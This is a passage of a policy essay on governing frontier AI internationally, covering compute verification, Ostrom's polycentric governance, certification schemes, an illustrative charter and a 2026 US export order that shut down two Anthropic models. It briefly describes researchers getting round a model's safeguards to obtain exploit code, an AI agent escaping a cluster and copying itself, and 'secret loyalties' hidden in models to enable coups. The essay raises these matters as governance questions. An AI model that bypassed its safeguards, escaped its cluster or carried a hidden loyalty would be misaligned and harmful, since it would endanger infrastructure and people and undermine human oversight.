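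In the analysis behind the first row, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owners deliberately hide it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 within a year, and if it improves tenfold a year, within six months. Satellites alone would therefore soon be of little use for detecting an undeclared project.

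Sales records help at any size. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million of the rest have no identifiable owner. Those million chips would be enough for more than thirty such training runs, but there is no sign that any one group has gathered them.

For chips whose owners are known, the least intrusive check is to time a chip's reply to a coded challenge from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Inspectors can use it to locate a chip but not to learn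 what the chip is doing.

It is harder to establish how chips are used. Software has recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust equipment inside every chip.

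Visits give the best evidence and intrude the most, but inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, dummy servers with real-looking serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped, and one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to verify the identity of their hosts, but each of these precautions takes inspectors further into the owner's business.

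Meters inside the chips could replace many visits. Combined with locks, they would also give headquarters the AI-run enforcement that makes a regulator resemble a state. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread. Ho's best guess is that by then sixteen chips could do what takes 29,000 today. Ansari also finds that, of twenty methods, those a treaty most needs are the least mature.

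### Could control stop at the factory?

A supporter of a limited body can reply that inspectors could leave ordinary users alone and monitor chip production instead. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes, TSMC still makes almost all AI chips and essentially controls the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Four chip designers used more than 90 per cent of both the packaging and the memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A few dozen inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip before anyone bought it.

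The concentration looks fairly durable. Peter Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. The clearest exception is China. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts how the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its export controls. Huawei now also has an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on its own chips, although Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Factory control would therefore need agreement from Beijing, but not yet from many others.

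Its weakness is that factory inspectors can do nothing about the 20 million chips already sold, and better methods make each of those chips more useful every year. Consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, might eventually matter too. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents and joined by ordinary internet connections, though those models are far smaller than frontier ones.

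Factory control could thus remain feasible well after it had stopped being sufficient. It might protect a threshold for most of a decade at threefold improvement, during which some old chips would wear out, but for perhaps three years at tenfold. It would also affect some buyers in the meantime. Peter Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering them towards renting chips from large data centres. A laptop owner wouldn't notice, but a university department might lose the right to own a cluster.

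### Most violations or every violation

The strength of this pressure depends on how many failures the body's members can tolerate. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of discovering each secret project, independently of the others. With ten projects, they find all ten about 35 per cent of the time. With a hundred, they find them all about once in 38,000 tries. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all hundred, they would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each. As computation gets cheaper and more people can break the rule, a body that must prevent every violation has to search more thoroughly to keep the same chance of success.

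A standards body with the same inspectors would be doing well. If nine in ten developers test their models properly and report their accidents, the world is safer, and the tenth doesn't cancel the benefit. Avellar and Grunewald likewise think export-control checks that people can evade are still worth having if they make smuggling more expensive. Peter Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI, agrees that comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little use for rules based on liability or company reports.

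Some international rules need hardly any inspection. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a direct line open between rival powers in a crisis. He argues that each side gains from these rules even if the other cheats, because an army that lets its own machines escalate endangers itself first. The value of a pause to each side, by contrast, depends on whether the other obeys it.

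A standards body may still come under pressure to do more. After a serious accident, its members might ask why it hadn't known about the laboratory responsible, and its director would ask for more powers. Governments could recognise that request as a change to the body's mandate. If the founders had instead charged the body with preventing every dangerous system, the director could ask for the same powers under its existing mandate.

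## Can the authorities around it keep it in check?

When the director of a global AI body asks for more power, someone must be able to refuse her, and judges may take years to rule. Keeping the body limited therefore depends on the national regulators, ministries and courts around it. The best-known evidence that many authorities can govern something together comes from Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

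### What Ostrom found

Ostrom and her colleagues gathered case studies of irrigation canals, fisheries, pastures and forests that many people shared. Economists had expected such resources to fail unless a government or a private owner took charge, because each user gains by taking more than a fair share. Some did fail, but others lasted for generations under rules the users made themselves.

The survivors shared some general features, but no single rule explained the difference. The researchers counted 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take. Among the survivors, most people affected by the rules could help to change them. The monitors were users or answered to users. A first offence brought a small penalty, and repeat offenders faced larger ones. Where a resource belonged to a larger system, its organisations were nested, so that farmers along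 one ditch might run their own affairs and join with farmers along other ditches to run the main canal.

Studies of police forces gave similar results. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, recalls that her team never found a large department that provided better direct service to citizens than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. But cities did better when a few large providers ran crime laboratories and radio systems. By analogy, a global AI body might run a shared laboratory for testing models and leave routine supervision to national regulators.

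An experiment in Colombia suggests that rules imposed by outsiders can damage voluntary cooperation. Villagers played a game in which they chose how long to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages the players could talk to one another, and in five others they faced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a fine for exceeding it. The players under the official limit harvested more than those who could talk. An AI inspectorate that visits rarely and enforces rules its members had no part in making might have a similar effect.

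Her cases also cast doubt on the assumption, made in models of self-enforcing limits, that one breach ends cooperation for good. The researchers found no group of users who punished one another that way. Governments facing an overreaching director would probably start with something small, such as delaying a visa. That makes resistance easier to start, but it also gives the director less to fear from a first offence.

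### From canals to data centres

Ostrom's best-documented groups had between 50 and 15,000 members and lived within one country. In 2010 she extended her argument to climate change. Families that insulate their houses save money, and cities that cut traffic get cleaner air, so both have reasons to act before governments agree on a treaty. Ostrom adds in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that a policy adopted only at the global level is unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms. She still considered global efforts necessary, partly because larger units can deal with free-riders and "local tyrants". The political scientist Michael McGinnis has treated the extension as an open question, and *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (2016) asks in its subtitle whether the "constitutional fit" is right.

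Some AI safety measures benefit whoever adopts them. A company that guards its model weights protects its own property, and a country that tests models before its hospitals use them protects its own patients. Such measures could spread without much help from a global body. Declining to train a dangerous but profitable system is different, because the company or country that declines gives up the profit while everyone else shares the benefit.

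Farmers can also see when a neighbour's field is wet, and a season of stolen water ruins only a few crops, so they can learn from the failure and change the rules. A secret training run is much harder to see, and if a system can kill millions of people, nobody gets to adjust the rules after the first mistake. Everyone on a canal also knows when it has run dry, while governments don't agree on how serious the danger from AI is.

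Frontier AI looks easier in one respect, because the group whose behaviour matters most is small. There are only a handful of leading developers and even fewer makers of advanced chips. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which helps.

Another objection is that Ostrom's results may have depended on the state's power to coerce. Jouni Paavola argues in *Climate Change* that "governance is what governments do", whereas many writers define governance by the absence of state coercion. He sees the state as a set of arenas for collective action. The California water users Ostrom studied as a student negotiated knowing they could go to court and ask the legislature for help. Governments negotiating about AI have much weaker courts to turn to, so we should expect her results to carry over best where members would comply without being forced.

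### Refusing and obeying

The authorities around a central body can restrain it, but they can also become its local branches. In the United States, a 1993 federal law ordered local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued, and in 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme.

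Congress had more success with money. In 1984 it decided to withhold some highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota sued and lost, and by 1988 every state had complied. South Dakota had a legal right to refuse, but it would have lost highway money by doing so. In 2012 the court limited such pressure, ruling that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money if they declined to expand that health programme.

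A national AI regulator can therefore restrain the director only if it may lawfully refuse her, its country can withstand the consequences, and it has enough expertise to tell whether she is right. A regulator with four staff members, all trained at her headquarters, would probably do what she asked even if the law clearly allowed it to refuse.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a body that would work almost entirely through national regulators. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, or more exactly jurisdictions, and leave companies to national authorities. The scheme has six steps:

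1. A group of states founds the organisation. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could be enough to start.
2. The organisation works with national regulators to write minimum standards. These might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
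3. Each participating state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. A state without enough experts can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
4. The organisation audits each state, checking whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
5. States that pass receive a certificate. They may then refuse products that involve AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips.
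6. In a stronger version, a state must impose these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The design has advantages for a limited body. The body's staff would seldom enter a leading laboratory, so governments would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors will copy secrets. Trager and colleagues call the national agencies a "firewall". States could also choose how to meet a standard, which should appeal to governments that want national choice, such as Japan's.

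However, certificates can mislead. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures: the certified party doesn't do what the symbol promises, or the programme misses its own goals. A country could pass because it has a good statute, even if its regulator never inspects anyone. The Financial Action Task Force raised the share of countries complying with its recommendations from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

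### Where coercion comes back

Importers and customs officers, rather than the organisation itself, would apply the pressure, which could be severe. One version of the import rule would require that any AI used in developing a product come from a certified jurisdiction. In 2023 that might have covered a modest share of trade, but as more firms use AI in design and planning, it could cover most manufactured goods. A small exporting country could then still legally refuse the standards, much as South Dakota could refuse to raise its drinking age, but it would lose far more than the highway money South Dakota stood to lose.

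The sixth step also changes the position of countries inside the scheme. Suppose the organisation decertifies Kenya for bad reasons, and Tanzania agrees that the reasons are bad. Tanzania can keep trading with Kenya under the weaker version, but under the stronger one it must stop or lose its own certificate.

Trager and colleagues present this as a strength. International agreements often fail because each state leaves it to others to punish violators, while here punishment happens by default and states must organise to avoid it. But a self-enforcing limit on the organisation depends on members organising to resist it. The stronger version makes it harder for members to excuse a state that cheats, but also harder for them to protect a state the organisation mistreats.

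States with large markets would keep more freedom than others. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow until the scheme fell back to its weaker version or collapsed. The organisation would therefore have reason to treat the United States or China carefully, but it could decertify Tanzania at little risk to itself.

### Audits of aviation safety

Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes safety standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines and airports, but it cannot ground an aeroplane. After its audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries helped train local staff, and three other countries offered free courses.

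Individual governments decide whom to exclude. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own checks on whether other countries meet ICAO standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, so Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023, though they could keep their existing ones. Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

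The Boeing 737 MAX case is better evidence about restraint, because the regulator at fault was the strongest one. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and other countries had largely accepted its judgment. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European regulator followed on 12 March, but the FAA waited until 13 March. The other authorities did not act as a check on the FAA until they stopped relying on American expertise and decided for themselves.

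Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines, radar and training surely account for much of the fall, so we can't tell from these figures how much the audits contributed.

AI would be harder to supervise this way than aviation. Border officials can turn away an aircraft, but a customer can reach a foreign model over the internet. An air crash also becomes public within hours, and its damage is limited. The great powers largely agree on preventing air crashes, but Trager and colleagues expect their interests in AI to diverge. The aviation treaty covers only civil aircraft, and the certification scheme likewise leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

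### One body or many?

In 2020 Cihon and colleagues compared a single AI organisation with a patchwork of many, using the history of trade and environmental treaties. A single body has more political influence, and poor countries can send delegates to one meeting more easily than to thirty. But a single body is slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A single body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership, and one that survives without achieving much can block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

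In *International Affairs* in 2024, Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi took the more definite view that rivalry between states, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement about priorities made an ambitious new organisation unrealistic. They preferred to strengthen existing institutions and the coordination between them. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no binding controls, fits their prediction fairly well.

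Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want many centres of power for a different reason. They argue that some AI systems now influence society so much that lawyers should treat them as a fourth actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, though they don't claim these systems are conscious. Under their federal scheme, the four actors would check one another so that none gathers too much economic, informational or physical power. The scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave other political and economic systems for separate study. A global body would need China as a member, so the scheme is more useful for organising the body's democratic members than for the body as a whole.

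Dispersed authority also leaves gaps. For decades, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that the climate treaties were trying to reduce. Governments resolved the contradiction only with an amendment in 2016. In AI, the largest gap is probably military. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions for defence or national security in many countries' AI rules. Governments often don't publish any rules that apply instead, so outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist.

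Governments and companies can also take a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Richer countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. Such forum shopping can also help, as when talks on landmines stalled in one forum and campaigners and sympathetic governments wrote a ban elsewhere. According to Cihon and colleagues, successful forum shoppers are usually powerful, and most often American.

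A patchwork of regulators can respond slowly because none of them has the job of acting first. Regulators took three days to reach the same decision on the 737 MAX, which was quick for governments but would be a slow response to an AI agent copying itself between computers. However, a small group of like-minded states can often agree on a rule years before a universal organisation does. Dispersing authority therefore works reasonably well for writing standards but poorly for handling emergencies.

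### An illustrative charter

The illustrative charter below combines a small global body with strong national regulators. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and its numbers are placeholders that negotiators would have to justify.

1. *Powers.* The body may write safety standards for frontier AI, certify national regulators, collect incident reports, and inspect civilian data centres able to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. It has an implied power only where a listed power could not work without it. Sites that a developer uses together for one training run count as one site.
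2. *Prohibitions.* The body may not own frontier compute, hold keys that switch off chips, read users' requests, forbid research or publication, levy taxes, use or authorise force, or enter military sites. It may not require members to punish another country.
3. *Organs.* A Council of all members makes the rules, an Inspectorate under a Director applies them, and a Tribunal settles disputes. Nobody may serve in two of these organs. National supreme courts choose half of the judges and the Council chooses the rest. A judge stays in office until a successor arrives.
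4. *Money.* The Council votes the budget every year. No member pays more than 15 per cent of it, and fees from companies may not exceed a tenth.
5. *Votes.* A decision that widens the body's reach needs two-thirds of all members, including at least five of the six members with the most frontier compute. A simple majority of all members, or any four of those six, can suspend an inspection or dismiss the Director.
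6. *Thresholds.* By the wider vote in clause 5, the Council may lower the threshold once a year, by no more than a factor of three, to a floor of 10²⁴. Going lower requires every member's ratification.
7. *Emergencies.* For 30 days after a serious incident, the Director may inspect smaller sites if evidence links them to it. The Council may extend this period twice by the wider vote.
8. *Review.* Any member or inspected company may bring a case. The Tribunal must decide urgent cases within a week, and until then inspectors may not take away copied data. Every two years, auditors from three national audit offices publish a report on the body.
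9. *Expiry.* Each power in clause 1 ends after eight years unless the Council renews it in a separate vote, by the same majority. The Council may not make any power permanent.
10. *Withdrawal.* A member may leave after a year's notice, and the body may not penalise it for doing so.

Most of this design is borrowed from existing institutions and proposals. Clause 1 takes its narrow view of implied powers from Judge Hackworth's dissent in the Bernadotte case. The mixed Tribunal adapts Weiler and Sarmiento's suggestion for the EU. The rule about judges' successors would prevent a single government from emptying the court, which happened at the World Trade Organization. The double majority resembles that of the Global Environment Facility, a fund whose formal votes need the support of 60 per cent of participating countries and of countries providing 60 per cent of contributions. Trager and colleagues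 suggest giving technologically advanced states a stronger voice, as the nuclear agency does with reserved board seats. The UN already uses national auditors. The 30-day limit comes from MIRI's draft treaty, and Cihon and colleagues recommend expiry clauses, among other devices, to keep an institution adaptable.

### Five tests

The easiest test is the director's original request to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. She doesn't need a lower threshold to catch developers who split a training run among small sites, because clause 1 already covers them. To lower it for other reasons, she needs the Council's vote. The Council can cut the threshold threefold now and threefold again next year, then reach 10²⁵ at the third vote, two years after the first. The United States and China can block her together, but neither can alone.

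This limit keeps up with methods that improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold a year, the limit will still work as written, but the body will be inspecting the wrong sites. Founders could allow larger cuts, but each increase would let a frightened majority bring many more owners under the body's oversight in a single vote.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a cluster of 3,000 chips and disables hospital computers in three countries. The Director can immediately enter that site and any others that evidence links to the escape, but she can't inspect every cluster of similar size. Her emergency powers end after 30 days if the Council does nothing, and after 90 days whatever it does. Members can go further by amending the charter, but all of them would have to agree.

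The charter fails this test if speed matters most. An agent can copy itself in minutes, but under clause 2 the Director has no switch to stop the chips it runs on, so she must telephone governments and ask them to act. Ninety days may also be too few to find every copy. Whether to give her a switch is probably the hardest choice in the charter, because requiring the consent of ten members would slow its use, while a switch that worked in minutes would bring the body much closer to a Leviathan.

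The third test is defiance by a great power. If the United States barred inspectors from a site with 200,000 chips, the Tribunal could rule against it, and the Council could withdraw the American regulator's certificate. Other members could then restrict American AI products in their own markets, as aviation regulators may refuse a foreign aircraft. But clause 2 does not require them to, and many would hesitate to give up the best models available. The American government could also leave after a year, or call the site military, which would put it outside the inspectors' reach.

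No charter could make a great power obey, so the limits cause only part of this weakness. Removing the right to withdraw would help little, because a country that defies inspectors can also ignore a ban on leaving. The exemption for military sites weakens the body more. Founders could require each member to declare the total number of chips at such sites without giving their locations, which would at least reveal a sudden transfer from civilian to military use. The United States or China may reject even that.

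The fourth test is capture by leading companies, which might persuade the Inspectorate to adopt standards that match their own methods and that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Cihon and colleagues note that lobbyists have only one body to influence when governance is centralised, although powerful companies can also afford to attend every meeting when it is split among many organisations. The charter keeps company fees low, lets outsiders audit the body, and leaves national regulators free to set stricter rules.

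However, Clause 5 could also help the same companies avoid scrutiny. The six members with the most compute are also the most likely to speak for large developers, and any four of them can suspend an inspection. This protects members if the Director overreaches, but it also lets governments shield their own companies from a Director who is doing the job well. Founders might let the Tribunal overrule a suspension that serves no lawful purpose. They might also bar anyone who has worked for a developer in the previous two years from becoming an inspector. That would reduce conflicts of interest, but most people who understand frontier training work for developers, so the rule could leave the Inspectorate without staff who understand what they are inspecting.

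The last test is reliance on AI for inspection. Suppose software examines power and network records from 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. If it judges both guilty and innocent sites correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will flag about 55 sites, only about five of them guilty. Human inspectors would have to check all 55. If they trusted the software instead, around 50 innocent owners would face accusations.

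Clause 2 forbids the body from owning frontier compute, so it would have to rent its tools from members or from the companies it inspects. A developer could hardly be a neutral supplier of software that judges its rivals. The body could compare models from two developers, let an accused owner repeat the analysis, and require a national inspector to sign each finding, so that a human official could still refuse. These checks could add days to each case, and an inspector who doesn't understand the analysis may sign whatever the software produces.

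## Who would hold the power if there were no such body?

The charter's weaknesses are a reason to reject it only if something better would take its place. Developers will keep building frontier AI whether or not governments set up an inspectorate, and somebody will decide who may use it. That could be one dominant state, two great powers acting together, or the companies themselves. Or nobody might be in charge overall, with every country and company competing and protecting itself as well as it can. The scope of power, the means of using it, and its freedom from correction matter as much in these cases as in a global body.

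### Eighteen days in June

The American order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is the best example so far of what one dominant state can do. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

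At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that from then on the company needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

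On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and found that all could produce the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat.

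Its legal basis was also doubtful. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat Fable 5's answers as a release of the technology, because users never receive the model's weights or code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. If the director of a global body interpreted its powers this broadly, the body's critics would call it competence creep.

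### Who could appeal?

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to annul the order. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Congress has made such cases harder to win by exempting export controls from the usual law on judicial review of government agencies (statute text on GovInfo). Legion had to argue, among other things, that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

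Foreign users were in a worse position. British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals piloting it, said Al Carns, a British member of parliament, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the American constitution, so a hospital in Leeds could not have relied on those rights, though it could have complained to its own government. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, but the Commission could not reverse the order. The United States would probably have answered a trade complaint by invoking the World Trade Organization's national security exception, and it could have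 appealed any adverse ruling to the organization's appeals court, which has no judges to hear the case.

Negotiation ended the shutdown. Anthropic trained new software that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Rozenshtein thinks the government had its own reason to settle, since a long ban could have weakened confidence in the American AI industry.

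According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

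The American government can therefore be corrected, but mostly by Americans. Its order was narrow in scope but drastic in its means, and the foreigners it targeted had no votes or enforceable rights. To them, the government looked much more like a Leviathan than an inspectorate with a few dozen staff would.

Its scope also appeared to be growing. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. Those tools don't reach every developer. The Center for Data Innovation points out that if foreign models have the same capability, restricting an American model pushes users towards systems that no American authority can monitor or switch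 off.

Most of the proposed remedies are domestic. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria, a written finding sent to congressional committees within 48 hours, and orders that expire after 30 days unless there is new evidence. War on the Rocks would give the government a narrow emergency power subject to judicial review. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is fair and transparent. These reforms would help companies more than foreigners, and the 30-day limit would not have shortened an 18-day ban.

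### Two powers instead of one

Two dominant states can at least restrain each other. If China had its own inspectors and equally good models, it could contradict an American official who exaggerated a danger. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this restraint when it lets either government veto the technical body's decisions. But it does little to protect a third country when the two powers agree.

Neither government has accepted anything like that treaty. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither side a right to inspect or stop anything. By the test used here, the dialogue has a potentially wide scope but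 almost no means.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide to what a two-power arrangement might become. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to limit how many countries had the bomb, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a committee of eighteen nations. Other governments won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The finished treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states, and none of them has given up its weapons.

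The treaty also probably made the world safer. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of building a bomb helped keep the number down too. Countries without the bomb accepted a lasting inequality and got a lower risk of nuclear war in return, which many of them considered a fair exchange.

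### Companies that hire their own auditors

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly.
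2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and fixes it if it doesn't.
3. An outside auditor checks both.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audits and makes managers act on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal means of enforcement, and the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

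The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is too early to judge the audits, but each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, as accountants do when they check a client's books.

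Unlike a state, a company cannot imprison anyone or seize property. But it can end a service for all its customers in an evening, as Anthropic did when it received the letter. Customers can move to a rival if a comparable one exists, and shareholders can replace a chief executive unless the executive's allies control the voting shares. Governments can also intervene. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is investigating several of the leading companies. Foreign governments have no role in the Accord.

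A more serious danger may be that a small group could use AI to seize power over a whole country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order, so the group would no longer need their cooperation.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Developers might hide a *secret loyalty* in a model, so that it appears to serve the army that bought it but actually serves someone at the company. Or a few people might keep the strongest AI capabilities for themselves, such as planning a takeover or breaking into military networks. The researchers propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing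 models for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the strongest capabilities.

No one has carried out such a coup, and armies may be slower to hand weapons to AI than the argument requires. But the argument applies whenever a few people control the best systems, whether they work for a company, a president or a global body. It therefore supports the charter's ban on owning frontier compute, and is also a good reason not to leave the auditing of frontier models to the firms that build them.

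### Shields or inspectors

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make people harder to attack than put someone in charge of protecting them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this approach *d/acc*, short for defensive accelerationism, though the *d* can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". Developers would speed up technologies that favour the defender. His examples include better vaccines and air filters against pandemics, software that engineers can prove secure, and tools that help people judge what they read.

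Buterin's argument is about politics as much as safety. When attack is easy, people need a strong ruler to protect them, or the strongest attacker becomes the ruler, whereas easy defence lets small communities stay independent, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. If he is right, better defences would weaken the first step of the critics' argument, because one defecting country could do less harm to the others.

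The June order shows the harm in ignoring defence. For two weeks it deprived the people who defend American infrastructure of Mythos 5, a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers did. Many separate defenders with several suppliers would have been less exposed to one official's decision.

Open competition has two problems of its own. First, it may not stay open, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead of the rest and become the dominant power that competition was meant to prevent. Second, defenses must be in place before an attack. A city can install air filters in advance against many germs, but it is hard to see what defense it could prepare against an AI system that finds a method of attack the defense's designers never considered.

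The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the second problem its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb with some metal, glass and a battery. Physics happens to make nuclear bombs difficult to build, but nobody knew that before doing the research.

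According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction. Bostrom thinks the evidence doesn't justify confidence that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

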